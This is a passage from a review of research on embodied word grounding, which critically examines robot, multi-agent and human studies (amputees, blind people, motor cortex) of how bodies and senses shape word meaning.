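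However, the p-values are probably too small, because pairs of commands are not independent. Twenty commands make 190 pairs, so the 188 pairs at the highest threshold could have come from as few as 20 commands. If viewers had odd ideas about one of them, up to 19 pairs would be affected. Voting was also uneven, with a median of six votes per person and 3,963 from one person, roughly an eighth of the total. A better test would shuffle the vectors among the commands many times, recalculate the correlation each time, and count how often it was at least as strong as the real one.

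The threshold also changes which words are in the data. Matthews and Bongard list the five closest pairs among the 300 single words with the most votes, and four of them are two forms of the same verb, such as "swim" and "swimming" or "dance" and "dancing". A viewer who preferred the red robot at "dance" would presumably prefer it at "dancing" too. If many such pairs passed the threshold, some of the correlation reflects English grammar and is little evidence about robots.

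Matthews and Bongard give three possible reasons why popular commands showed a better match. The estimates for rare commands may be too noisy. Viewers may have favoured robots that acted similarly on similar commands, which then made those commands popular. Or viewers may have instinctively proposed commands that produce such a match. One could separate the first reason from the other two by randomly discarding votes for the popular commands until they had as few as the rare ones. If the correlation vanished, noise alone could explain the difference.

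### One family of bodies out of six

To find out whether the match depended on the body, Matthews and Bongard repeated the calculation within each of the six largest lineages, each descended from a single random ancestor. Mutations changed the angles of a robot's parts, so relatives looked alike and the lineages looked very different from one another. The correlation was significant in one of the six lineages. They take this to suggest that morphology influences the match.

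They used a threshold of one vote for this analysis, where the full data had shown no correlation. Splitting the votes six ways probably left too few for a higher threshold, but as a result the only comparison between bodies used the noisiest version of the measure. The comparison also repeats the 2019 mistake of inferring a difference because one result was significant and the others were not.

A more basic problem, Matthews and Bongard point out, is that the large lineages mostly lived at different times during the nine months. Different viewers therefore judged them, and those viewers may have differed in the commands they gave and in how honestly they judged. A lineage alive when viewers were asking for "walk", "walking" and "run" would have had an easier test than one that received "math".

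A copied robot inherited its parent's neural network along with its body, and about half the mutations changed only the network. The successful lineage may have succeeded because it started with a network that happened to respond well to word vectors. To separate the effects of body and network, researchers would have to take one body from each lineage, train many new networks for each, and show all the resulting robots to the same viewers with the same commands.

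More recent projects have collected such judgements carefully, though for a different purpose. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two robot control programs one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which was which. They made 612 comparisons, all on the same type of arm. The statistical model for ranking the programs gives each one a general ability and a separate adjustment for different groups of tasks. A similar model applied to the Twitch votes could distinguish a robot that wins at everything from one that wins only on certain commands.

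For *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,500 comparisons of simulated robots from paid online workers. They found that people judged more accurately when they had to write down a reason. In the Twitch project, viewers only had to type one letter. Both projects compare control programs, so neither shows which bodies learn words more easily.

*Twitch Plays Simulated Soft Robotics* (Kafley, 2022) later used the Twitch format for a different purpose, letting viewers create soft robots together.

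### The quadruped's two results

If some bodies were generally better at grounding words, the same kinds of body should do well in different experiments. The 2017 and 2019 studies both used "stop" and words for moving, and they had three kinds of robot in common.

| Kind of body | 2017: predicting people's votes on "move" and "stop" | 2019: keeping still on an unheard word for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
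| Quadruped | no better than with shuffled votes | as still as on the trained words |
| Two cylinders with a hinge | too few approved examples to train a critic | real vectors helped, but it moved more than on the trained words |
| Ball with a pendulum swinging in one plane | better than with shuffled votes, but worse than the starfish and the table | real vectors helped without sensors, apparently not with them |

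The quadruped did best in the 2019 study and worst of these three, or close to it, in the 2017 study. These results are compatible because the studies measured different abilities. Matthews and colleagues (2019) tested whether a robot obeyed a word it had never received, while Mahoor and colleagues (2017) tested whether a separate network could guess what people would say about a robot's movements.

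The machines also had little in common beyond their names. The 2019 quadruped had touch sensors only in its lower legs, while the 2017 one had them in every part, and its hinges let it move only sideways. A programmer's formula guided evolution in the 2019 work, whereas viewers' votes guided it in 2017.

Low mobility could explain both results. The quadruped was the least mobile body in 2019, which may have helped it keep still when given an unfamiliar word for stopping. If the 2017 quadruped also moved little, viewers may have struggled to tell whether it was moving, which would have made their votes hard to predict. This is speculative, since Mahoor and colleagues do not report how far each body travelled. If it is right, the quadruped ranked high on one test and low on the other because of how much it moved, even if its movements fitted the structure of language equally well in both.

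## Experiments that vary an agent's senses or its experience of action

The Vermont group changed a robot's body and studied the effect on its words. Other researchers have changed something narrower, such as what an agent can see or hear, or its experience of action while its body stays the same. The only one of these studies that changes a body's shape has robots judge whether they fit through a gap, and it involves no words.

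### Colour words and a claim that the problem was solved

The oldest of these experiments concern colour. Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme had simulated agents play two games, as Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) recount in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*. In the first game, an agent practised telling colours apart and so formed colour categories. In the second, one agent named a colour and another had to pick it out. The agents developed colour categories and labels that they could use to communicate with each other. Bleys and colleagues later got the same result with physical robots, which saw each scene from different positions.

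In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) uses the colour game as his main example to support the claim in the title. He calls a symbol grounded when the system has a method for deciding whether the concept applies, such as a program that classifies camera images. By that standard, Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could go to the next room and approach the big pyramid on command, already had grounded symbols. But its programmers had written every method, so the meanings were really theirs. Steels thinks robots that learn from labelled examples, as Roy's did, also fall short, because people choose the examples and supply the words. Agents must develop the concepts and the words themselves, as they do in the colour game. His objective test is whether they win such games increasingly often.

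This standard does not require two agents to mean exactly the same thing. Steels argues that even people who talk every day never have identical networks of words and concepts. If one diner asks for the wine and the other passes the vinegar, both learn to tell the bottles apart more carefully. People can at most coordinate their meanings well enough to act together. On this view, a difference in bodies is one of many differences between agents and matters only when it makes the game fail.

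Winning the game is a modest achievement, though, because the colour agents have learned only words tied directly to things. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi identified the next step, learning words through other words, as the part that most needed research. In terms of Harnad's example, the agents have learned the equivalent of "horse" and "stripes", but nobody could teach them "zebra" by telling them it is a horse with stripes.

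Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, object that most such models reduce meaning to a mapping from signals to objects. They trace the signaling games used in these models to the philosopher David Lewis's work on coordination. In Lewis's game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both benefit if the action suits the situation. Arbitrary signals can become conventions this way. People also use natural languages to discuss abstract things and exploit ambiguity, which a mapping from signals to objects does not explain.

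### Agents that perceive the same thing differently

Ohmer and colleagues used a game of this type to test whether the way agents see affects the language they develop. Their 64 objects came in four colours, four sizes and four shapes. Before the game, they trained some agents' vision so that, for instance, all red objects looked alike. These biases shaped which differences the agents' messages described. When the agents' vision could change during the game, communicating also led partners to see the objects in more similar ways.

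Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, went further and gave the two agents different senses. The sender hears a sound, such as a dog barking, and sends a string of bits (ones and zeros) to help the receiver choose the matching picture from several candidates. The receiver either sends bits back or ends the exchange by choosing a picture. The agents start with no common code, and training rewards correct choices. For comparison, Pitzer and Mihai trained a pair in which both agents hear, and they tested both pairs with messages of different lengths. They measured the receiver's uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when the receiver is completely confident in one candidate.

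| Message length | Accuracy, sound to picture | Accuracy, sound to sound | Uncertainty, sound to picture | Uncertainty, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 bits | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 bits | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 bits | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 bits | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Agents with different senses can therefore communicate, and with ten bits or more they are about as accurate as agents with the same sense. Pitzer and Mihai conclude that mixed pairs need longer messages, but this is based mostly on the five-bit row. The hearing pair was five points less accurate with ten bits than with five, so the smaller gaps in accuracy may be due to chance. The uncertainty is better evidence, because it was higher for the mixed pair at every length. But the experiment had no pair of agents that both see, so the extra uncertainty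 could come from the mismatch between the senses or from pictures being harder to tell apart than sounds.

Pitzer and Mihai also gave the sender from the mixed pair a new partner, the receiver from the hearing pair. Both agents hear, yet their accuracy was 9.2 per cent, no better than guessing. It rose to 53.3 per cent after two rounds of further training and 84.2 per cent after 100, while the sender's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5 to 71.2 per cent. The initial failure is weak evidence about the effect of the senses, because two hearing pairs trained separately would probably fail to understand each other too, as each pair invents its own arbitrary code.

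In these games a common reward pushes both agents towards the same code. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed it. Two agents look at the same photograph, cropped or flipped differently for each, and take turns as speaker and listener:

1. The speaker proposes a caption of up to five tokens from a vocabulary of 100 tokens that have no meaning at the start.
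2. The listener produces its own caption for the photograph.
3. The listener estimates how well each caption fits what it sees. It always accepts the proposal if that fits better. If the proposal fits half as well as its own caption, it accepts it half the time.
4. The listener trains on whichever caption it kept, and the two swap roles.

Neither agent is told whether the other understood it. Ochiai and colleagues trained the agents on about 118,000 photographs and tested them on 5,000 others, using three pairings of vision networks. One pair had identical copies of DINOv2, another had a larger and a smaller DINOv2, and the last had a DINOv2 and an MAE. The table gives agreement as a rank correlation, as in the Vermont argument. The accuracy figures come from tests in which one agent had to use the other's captions to choose among ten options, so guessing would give 10 per cent.

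| Pair of vision networks | Agreement between what they see | Agreement between their captions | Right caption for a photograph | Right photograph for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 92% | 76% |
| Larger and smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 88% | 62% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 59% | 36% |

The agents developed shared captions even when they saw very differently, but those captions worked less well. The moderately mismatched pair shared 39 per cent fewer captions than the identical pair, though each caption covered an equally narrow set of photographs. The most mismatched pair shared even fewer, and each covered a broader mixture of photographs. Captions from the MAE agent worked for the DINOv2 agent 70 per cent of the time, while captions from the DINOv2 agent worked for the MAE agent 48 per cent of the time.

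Ochiai and colleagues ran each condition only three times and did not test a pair of identical MAE agents, so some of the decline may come from MAE being less suited to the task. The agents also differed less than robots with different sensors would, because both received ordinary photographs and only the networks that processed them were different.

### Whether the agents share meanings

Two agents can agree on captions that carry little information about what they see. In one control experiment, Ochiai and colleagues made the listener accept every proposal. The structure of the two agents' captions still agreed closely (0.77), but the agents used only three or four different captions for everything, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. They found the right photograph for a caption 16 per cent of the time instead of 62. When the listener accepted proposals at random, at the normal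 rate, the agents did no better than chance at finding the photograph for a caption, and they found the right caption for a photograph 48 per cent of the time instead of 88. The captions carried much information about the photographs only when each listener checked them against its own perception.

In Pitzer and Mihai's experiment, the sender and the receiver use very different messages for the same kind of thing. Each agent understands a code that it does not use, like a Dutch speaker and a German speaker who each keep to their own language. The messages also have no parts with meanings of their own, so a listener could not take one apart and use the pieces to describe something new. When Pitzer and Mihai flipped the last bit in the messages about hearts, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, although that bit was always off in messages about other classes.

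The sender's messages varied with the pitch of the sound even when the receiver saw only pictures, so the receiver may not understand everything in them. The two agents refer to the same class of thing, but the messages also reflect a sound that only the sender hears.

In both studies, a message picks out the same class of things for both agents, so they share reference in a thin sense. That is enough for Steels, who expects no more than coordination even from people. It falls short of what Harnad wanted from a language, because nobody showed that the agents could combine messages, draw conclusions from them or notice when a partner misused one.

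The results are evidence against a version of the meaning claim that says agents with different senses cannot use a word for the same thing. They fit the learnability claim better, because a greater mismatch between agents made their shared vocabulary smaller and less reliable. The agents in both studies had information beyond structure to help them match words to things. Pitzer and Mihai paired each sound with the right kind of picture and rewarded correct choices. Ochiai and colleagues had both agents look at the same photograph, which ties their captions to the same thing, much as pointing at an object does.

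### Bodies that judge which gaps they fit through

Some words, such as "passable", depend on the body more directly than the names of things do, because whether a gap is passable depends on who wants to go through it. Pigozzi, Woodman and colleagues (2023), including Josh Bongard of the Vermont group, tested whether some bodies are better than others at detecting this kind of affordance in *Morphology Choice Affects the Evolution of Affordance Detection in Robots*. Pigozzi's doctoral thesis, *Harnessing the Power of Collective Intelligence* (2023), gives the full account.

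The simulated robots were made of soft cubes that moved by swelling and shrinking. The flatworm was a plain five-by-five slab, the starfish had four limbs and spanned nine cubes, and the gecko spanned six cubes and had many small protrusions. Each cube contained a copy of the same small neural network, which controlled the cube's movement and voted on whether the gap ahead was passable. The majority vote counted as the robot's judgement. The robots had no cameras, so they had to judge the gap by touch.

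Each robot faced a gap one cube wide, which it could not get through, and two gaps one cube narrower than its body, which it could squeeze through. It had to go through the passable gaps, stop in front of the impassable one and vote correctly in all three cases. Its voting score was its worst result of the three. Pigozzi and colleagues evolved the networks in ten separate runs for each body, with 10,000 evaluations per run.

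The best starfish voted correctly at least 76 per cent of the time on average, significantly better than robots that voted at random. In a typical case, a starfish began by voting "passable". When the tip of one limb touched a wall, the vote changed there, and the change spread through the body and lasted after the limb lost contact. Geckos did better than starfish. Flatworms stayed at around 50 per cent, no better than random voting.

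This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the 2019 study. Every body's network had 158 adjustable parameters, so controller size cannot explain the differences, and Pigozzi compared the bodies directly with one another. The result is therefore better evidence that a body can make something harder to learn. The flatworms had stopped improving, so longer evolution probably would not have helped them, though a larger network might have.

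The scoring method weakens the comparison a little. The score starts at 100 per cent and drops only for wrong votes cast after the robot first touches a wall. Pigozzi writes that this rewards robots for arriving early, but the printed formula favours late arrival, because a late robot has less time to vote wrongly. A robot that arrived halfway through the trial and then voted at random would score 75 per cent. The controls with random votes had the same advantage and still scored lower than the starfish, so this advantage cannot explain all of the results, but it could have helped slow bodies against fast ones.

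Three bodies are also too few to show what made the difference. In an early abstract on their project page, Pigozzi and colleagues stated that more complex bodies evolve more accurate detection than simpler ones. Their published abstract states only that some bodies help and others do not. A plausible reason the flatworm failed is that it has no limb to probe a wall with, but the starfish and the gecko differ from it in many other ways too.

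The experiment gave the robots no words. If someone attached "passable" to the majority vote, the gecko could learn the word from its own experience, but the flatworm, with this network, could not. The word would also apply to different gaps for different bodies, because the starfish may not get through a gap that the flatworm can. It could still mean the same thing for each body, just as a tall person and a short person agree on what "reachable" means but disagree about which shelves are reachable.

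### Changing experience while the body stays the same

The remaining experiments keep the body the same and change what a system learns from action. Word vectors put opposites such as "fast" and "slowly" close together, a problem that Minori Toyoda and colleagues addressed in *Embodying Pre-Trained Word Embeddings Through Robot Actions*. Their small humanoid robot, NAO, pushed, pulled or slid coloured cubes, slowly or fast, with either hand. Each action came with a three-word description, such as "push red slowly", and a neural network learned to turn descriptions into movements and vice versa. The researchers placed an extra set of connections, the retrofit layer, between the word2vec vectors and this network. The layer learned to adjust the vectors to suit the robot's actions.

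Each of the eight basic words had four synonyms, and the researchers held out one word from every group of five. They then tested the physical robot on new combinations of action and cube arrangement. The robot succeeded if it moved the correct hand far enough in the correct direction and at the correct speed.

| Held-out words in the description | Success with adjusted vectors | Success with original vectors |
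|---|---|---|
| none | 94% | 89% |
| verb | 83% | 72% |
| colour | 56% | 28% |
| speed | 94% | 89% |
| all three | 56% | 28% |

In the adjusted vectors, the words for "slowly" and the words for "fast", including the held-out words, formed clearly distinct groups. But the adjustment was hardly necessary. Given descriptions made up entirely of held-out words, the robot chose the right speed 95 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 93 per cent with the adjusted ones, with which it failed on "rapidly". After training on four words for each speed, the network could apparently find the difference in the original vectors. This agrees with Luisto's finding that a neural network can extract some information about opposites that the distance between vectors alone does not reveal.

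The gains came mainly from colours and verbs, though "olive" caused much of the remaining trouble with those words. The robot behaved as though "olive", a yellowish green, meant red, because the word's vector had ended up near those of the words for red.

Toyoda and colleagues show that experience of action can improve a text embedding, but they used only one robot, so their results do not show whether the improvement depended on its body. The adjusted vectors for colour words probably reflect the cubes on the table more than the arms that moved them. Repeating the training on a robot with wheels and a gripper, then comparing the two sets of adjusted vectors, would show how much the body contributes.

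In *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations*, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2023) had a simulated agent place nine kinds of object on top of a cube 10,000 times. The software recorded 43 numbers each time, such as the object's position before and after. A cube stays put, for example, while a sphere rolls off. A neural network learned similar representations for objects that behaved alike. It had never trained on cones or cylinders, but it grouped them with flat objects when they stood on a flat side and with round ones when they lay on a curved side.

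The researchers then took word vectors from four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLM. Using five examples of each word, they calculated a simple transformation from these vectors to the object space. They could calculate it from object names alone and then check whether "flat" was mapped among the flat objects and "round" among the round ones. They scored this with F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. ALBERT's vectors scored 0.92, BERT's 0.89 and XLM's 0.73, but RoBERTa's only 0.34. "Stack" and "roll" were harder, with scores from 0.16 to 0.65. Five examples of those two words raised the scores to between 0.78 and 1.

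Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy conclude that learning object names usually helps with verbs and descriptive words more than the reverse, which matches children's tendency to learn nouns first. Their main evidence is how far apart the groups of words lie after the transformation. The F1 scores do not support this conclusion. With no examples of the tested words, the average F1 score across the four models is 0.52 for verbs and descriptive words learned through object names, and 0.57 for object names learned through verbs and descriptive words. Some of the tests also used as few as ten word examples. There is stronger evidence that a few known links can carry over to words that had none, at least for words as closely related as "cube" and "flat". The agent's body played almost no part, since the 43 numbers mostly describe objects.

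*Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to predict what an action does helps a system learn verbs. Each training example has a picture from before an action, a sentence describing the action and a picture from after it. One network learned only to produce the sentence from the two pictures. Others spent half of their training on that and the other half on predicting one picture from the sentence and the other picture. Ma and colleagues used 351,044 examples from real videos and 488,703 artificial ones, for which an image generator had drawn the result of the action. They measured surprisal, which is lower when the network gives the correct word a higher probability. A decrease of one bit means that the probability has doubled.

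On the artificial examples, prediction sped up the learning of verbs much more than that of nouns. A network that also learned to reconstruct the earlier picture was halfway through learning the verbs after about 340 training steps instead of 500, and halfway through the nouns after about 470 instead of 490. It learned result verbs, such as "open" or "slice", which name the change an action brings about, in about 30 per cent fewer steps. It learned manner verbs, such as "pet" or "lick", which describe how an action is done, no faster. Two still pictures show that something is now open but contain little information about how anyone moved.

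The advantage of verbs over nouns did not appear in the real videos, where prediction helped with both about equally. The network with the best mixture of training improved by 0.15 bits on manner verbs and 0.17 on the nouns that went with them, and by 0.28 bits on result verbs and 0.25 on their nouns.

Ma and colleagues also checked that the network was not simply benefiting from seeing more pictures by shuffling the sentences among examples that began with the same picture. The network still predicted pictures, but from the wrong actions. In every comparison, networks trained on the correct sentences were better at matching both verbs and nouns to the outcome shown.

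This network has no body. It learned from pictures of what others had done or from AI-generated pictures, so a learner can improve at "open" without moving limbs of its own. A body's design should also matter least for result verbs, because a hand, a gripper or a robot's wheel can all leave the same door open. Manner verbs are more likely to show an effect of the body, since a robot on wheels and a robot on legs could follow "open" equally well and still differ on "tiptoe".

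## Studies of people with different bodies and senses

Researchers can't redesign a person's body to see how word meanings change, but people's bodies already differ. Most people throw with the right hand and some with the left, and a few were born without hands or have never seen light. If a body's design fixes what a word can mean, as the meaning claim holds, someone born without hands should understand "shovel" differently from someone who has used one. People are also easier to test than robots in one respect, because they can compare words, define them and name what they see. Researchers therefore don't have to infer everything from how well people follow commands.

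### "Kick", "pick" and "lick" in the motor cortex

In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2004, Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller found that reading "kick" activates the brain areas that control kicking. The motor cortex, which controls movement, has separate areas for the legs, the arms and the face. According to *Understanding in an instant*, "pick" and "lick" activate areas linked to the arms and face instead. Later recordings showed that motor regions respond within 140 to 170 milliseconds of a word becoming recognisable.

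Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller concluded that the "referential meaning of action words" has a correlate in the motor cortex. *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* quotes this conclusion and disputes it, arguing that the activity comes from modelling a situation and not from understanding a word. *The time course of action and action-word comprehension in the human brain* (Hauk, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller, 2008) concedes that brain scans of this kind can be ambiguous, because people may imagine the action after they have understood the word. The motor cortex's early response to action words counts against deliberate imagining, but it could still be a very fast side effect of understanding them.

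Left- and right-handers allow a more direct test, because they use their bodies differently but speak the same language. The psychologist Daniel Casasanto has proposed that people with different bodies think in correspondingly different ways, which he calls the body-specificity hypothesis. In 2010, Willems, Hagoort and Casasanto scanned the brains of both groups while they read verbs for one-handed actions, such as "throw". Each group showed more activity in premotor areas, which help to plan movements, on the side of the brain that mainly controls its dominant hand, which is the side opposite that hand.

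Other brain-scanning studies conflict with that result. *The Body of Evidence* cites one by Hauk and Pulvermüller, who found that verbs for one-handed actions activated the left motor cortex in left-handers as well as right-handers. In *Hand specific representations in language comprehension*, Moody-Triantis, Humphreys and Gennari (2014) had right-handers perform actions with each hand and read sentences about the same actions. Brain activity during reading did not match the hand-specific patterns during movement.

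*The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction* uses handedness to argue that living things with different bodies simulate actions in different ways. Even if Willems and colleagues are right, left- and right-handers could simulate throwing on opposite sides of the brain and still mean the same thing by the word, since both call the same events "throwing", whichever hand the thrower uses.

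### Why an active brain area may not be a necessary one

Mahon and Caramazza argue that motor activity could be a side effect of understanding a word, much as someone who reads "lemon" may salivate without needing to do so to understand it. They allow sensory and motor information at best "a supportive but not necessary role", as quoted in *Dissociation between Semantic Representations for Motion and Action Verbs*. Brain scans can't distinguish these possibilities, because they would look the same whether the activity helped people understand the word or followed from understanding it. To find out, researchers have to disturb or remove the motor contribution and see whether understanding suffers.

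Some studies stimulate the motor areas from outside the head. *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding* reports that weak electric currents affect how people understand action verbs. Johari, Riccardi and colleagues (2022), in *HD-tDCS of primary and higher-order motor cortex affects action word processing*, also found an effect in healthy adults. These results are evidence for a motor contribution, but stimulation is not very selective. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), discussing magnetic stimulation in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, point out that disturbing one area can also affect connected areas, including visual areas that respond to body parts.

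Illness and injury raise a similar problem. *Developmental Coordination Disorder Affects the Processing of Action-Related Verbs* takes the difficulties that people with poor motor coordination have with these verbs as support for the embodied view. Many patients with Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders also have trouble recognising actions, but their brain damage usually extends beyond the motor system. *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing* (Argiris, Budai and colleagues, 2020) avoided this difficulty by testing 20 patients awaiting surgery whose damage was confined to a small region around the motor cortex, and found that they processed action verbs without impairment. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away over three years. J.R. had increasing difficulty performing actions but still recognised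 them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

### Two influential effects that disappeared

Some experiments look for the body's influence in how people move while they process language. If understanding "Art handed you the pen" involves simulating a movement towards oneself, the sentence should speed up a real movement in that direction. Glenberg and Kaschak reported this result in 2002 and called it the action-sentence compatibility effect. In their first experiment, with 35 people, responses took about 1.8 seconds, and the effect was 155 milliseconds.

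In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed another key, which was either nearer to them or farther away. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,278 people.

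Native English speakers took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to release the key after a sentence about movement towards the listener when the next key was nearer, and 1,929 when it was farther away. For sentences about movement away, the times were 1,941 and 1,942. No laboratory found a significant effect. Morey and colleagues decided in advance to treat any effect below 2.5 per cent as negligible, and the combined estimate for native speakers was within about half a per cent of zero. They caution that their result undermines only this kind of behavioural evidence and has no clear implications for brain imaging.

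A consensus paper by researchers in the field, *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, replies that the average hides a pattern. In almost every laboratory, some people responded faster when the directions matched and others when they conflicted, so the scores formed two clusters on either side of zero. The paper also describes the procedure as complex. The clusters deserve study, but they do not support the original prediction that a match speeds people up, and a theory that counts either result as support is very hard to test.

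Montero-Melis, van Paridon and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for embodiment*, make the same complaint about a memory study by Shebani and Pulvermüller. In that study, 15 people saw four verbs for arm actions, such as "clap", or for leg actions, such as "hop". They then tapped a difficult drumming pattern with their hands or feet for six seconds before repeating the verbs. Drumming with the hands caused more errors on arm verbs, and drumming with the feet caused more on leg verbs. Nobody had predicted whether a matching movement would help or hinder memory. Montero-Melis and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and found only very weak evidence for the effect.

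They then ran the experiment with 77 people. Their data were 91 times more likely if the matching movement made no special difference than if it did. *Brain correlates of action word memory revealed by fMRI* reports that scans of 17 people remembering the same sort of words showed activity in their premotor cortex. Both results can be true if the motor system becomes active but memory doesn't depend on that activity. We can't learn much about meaning from either experiment, though, because people can remember four words for six seconds by silently repeating their sounds.

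### People born without hands

People born without a limb provide a cleaner test than any temporary disturbance, because they have no experience of moving that limb. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if these people do as well as everyone else on a task, the task does not require simulating the movement from experience.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without upper limbs. The participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew longer until they could name the action, and did as well as the comparison group. They then watched films that showed only dots of light on an actor's main joints. Relative to other people, three of the five were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions, but two were not. Vannuscorps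 and Caramazza concluded that vision alone could be enough to recognise actions even in these films.

Their 2023 study partly revised this conclusion. They added three participants, one of whom had neither arms nor legs, and compared all eight with 27 other people. Both groups needed a little under a second of film to name a mimed action. But when the actions were shown as moving dots, the seven participants with legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 leg actions, while the comparison group recognised 14 and 17. The woman with neither arms nor legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. The eight participants recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the actions were familiar to them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people recognise most actions by sight and use their own motor system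 as a supplement when the picture is poor.

These tasks concern seeing, but they also bear on words because the participants had to name the actions. Someone born without arms can watch a stranger's movements and correctly say "playing the violin". Consistent ratings of similar words would be weaker evidence, because they would not show that the person connects any word to the right action.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested written words more directly in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*. They compared 20 people with typical bodies to two people born with severely shortened or missing arms. One, a 53-year-old man, uses his feet to write with a pen and eat with a fork but cannot use a hammer. The other, a 47-year-old woman, drives a car but cannot use a shovel. Participants read 298 French verbs and decided as quickly as possible whether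 each named a concrete action, such as running, or an abstract one, such as hoping.

All the typical participants had performed the actions analyzed, but the other two had each performed only some of them. If experience of an action helps people understand its verb, the man should have responded faster to "write" than to a verb for something he had never done, after allowing for differences between the verbs in everyone else's response times. Vannuscorps and Caramazza detected no such advantage. They chose this task because earlier work had shown that people activate motor knowledge while doing it. But with only two such participants, they could easily have missed a small effect, and deciding that "shovel" names a bodily action takes much less knowledge than explaining how to shovel.

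### Words for light among people who have never seen it

Philosophers such as John Locke expected blind people to have very different concepts from sighted people. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested this in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* with 25 adults who had been blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The verbs included ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and ways of giving off light, such as "glow" and "sparkle". Another 266 sighted people rated some of the pairs online, to measure how much sighted people agree with one another.

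The comparison used the same rank correlation that the Vermont group used for structural match. For verbs of giving off light, the correlation with the online group's ratings was 0.93 for blind participants and 0.91 for sighted participants. For verbs of looking, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.84. Both groups separated "blaze" and "flash" from the dimmer "glow" and "twinkle", and steady light from intermittent light. Blind participants agreed with one another more than sighted participants did about words for touch and sound. Bedny and colleagues doubt that sharper senses explain this, and suspect that such words matter more in blind people's conversations.

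Ratings like these have the same weakness as the robot scores, because they record only how words relate to one another. Body C, the invented robot that ran when told to "stop", had all those relations right while getting every word wrong. Bedny and colleagues considered a similar worry, that blind participants might only be repeating patterns in other people's speech. They reply that blind people also use these words sensibly in conversation. Their best example is Kelly, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. When told to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. Kelly therefore knew how to prevent someone from seeing an object, which no table of word similarities contains.

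Brain scans suggest the same thing. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) compared 21 blind and 22 sighted people's activity in a region of the left temporal lobe that responds more to verbs than to nouns. That activity distinguished verbs for hand actions, mouth actions, light and sound about equally well in both groups. This finding, too, is about activation, so it cannot show that the region is essential, but it gives no sign that blind people's brains process "sparkle" as a meaningless word.

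### Grey elephants and yellow bananas

Blind and sighted people differ more clearly in their knowledge of particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers also recorded how the sighted participants described their piles. A high description score means that people used few words and mostly the same ones. The other columns show how closely the sorting agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement.

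| Sorted by | Ease of description | Blind group and sighted group | One blind person and sighted group | One sighted person and the other sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, although it was the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is, and conclude that they do not learn this mainly by memorising descriptions. Asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. About half also said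 that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

This kind of inference works badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. People may also seldom mention animals' colours, even though they are easy to describe, but Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about them less than other features. In the title of their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) attribute the problem to the language that blind people hear. If they are right, blind people may be able to learn the colours of animals from words but seldom get the chance.

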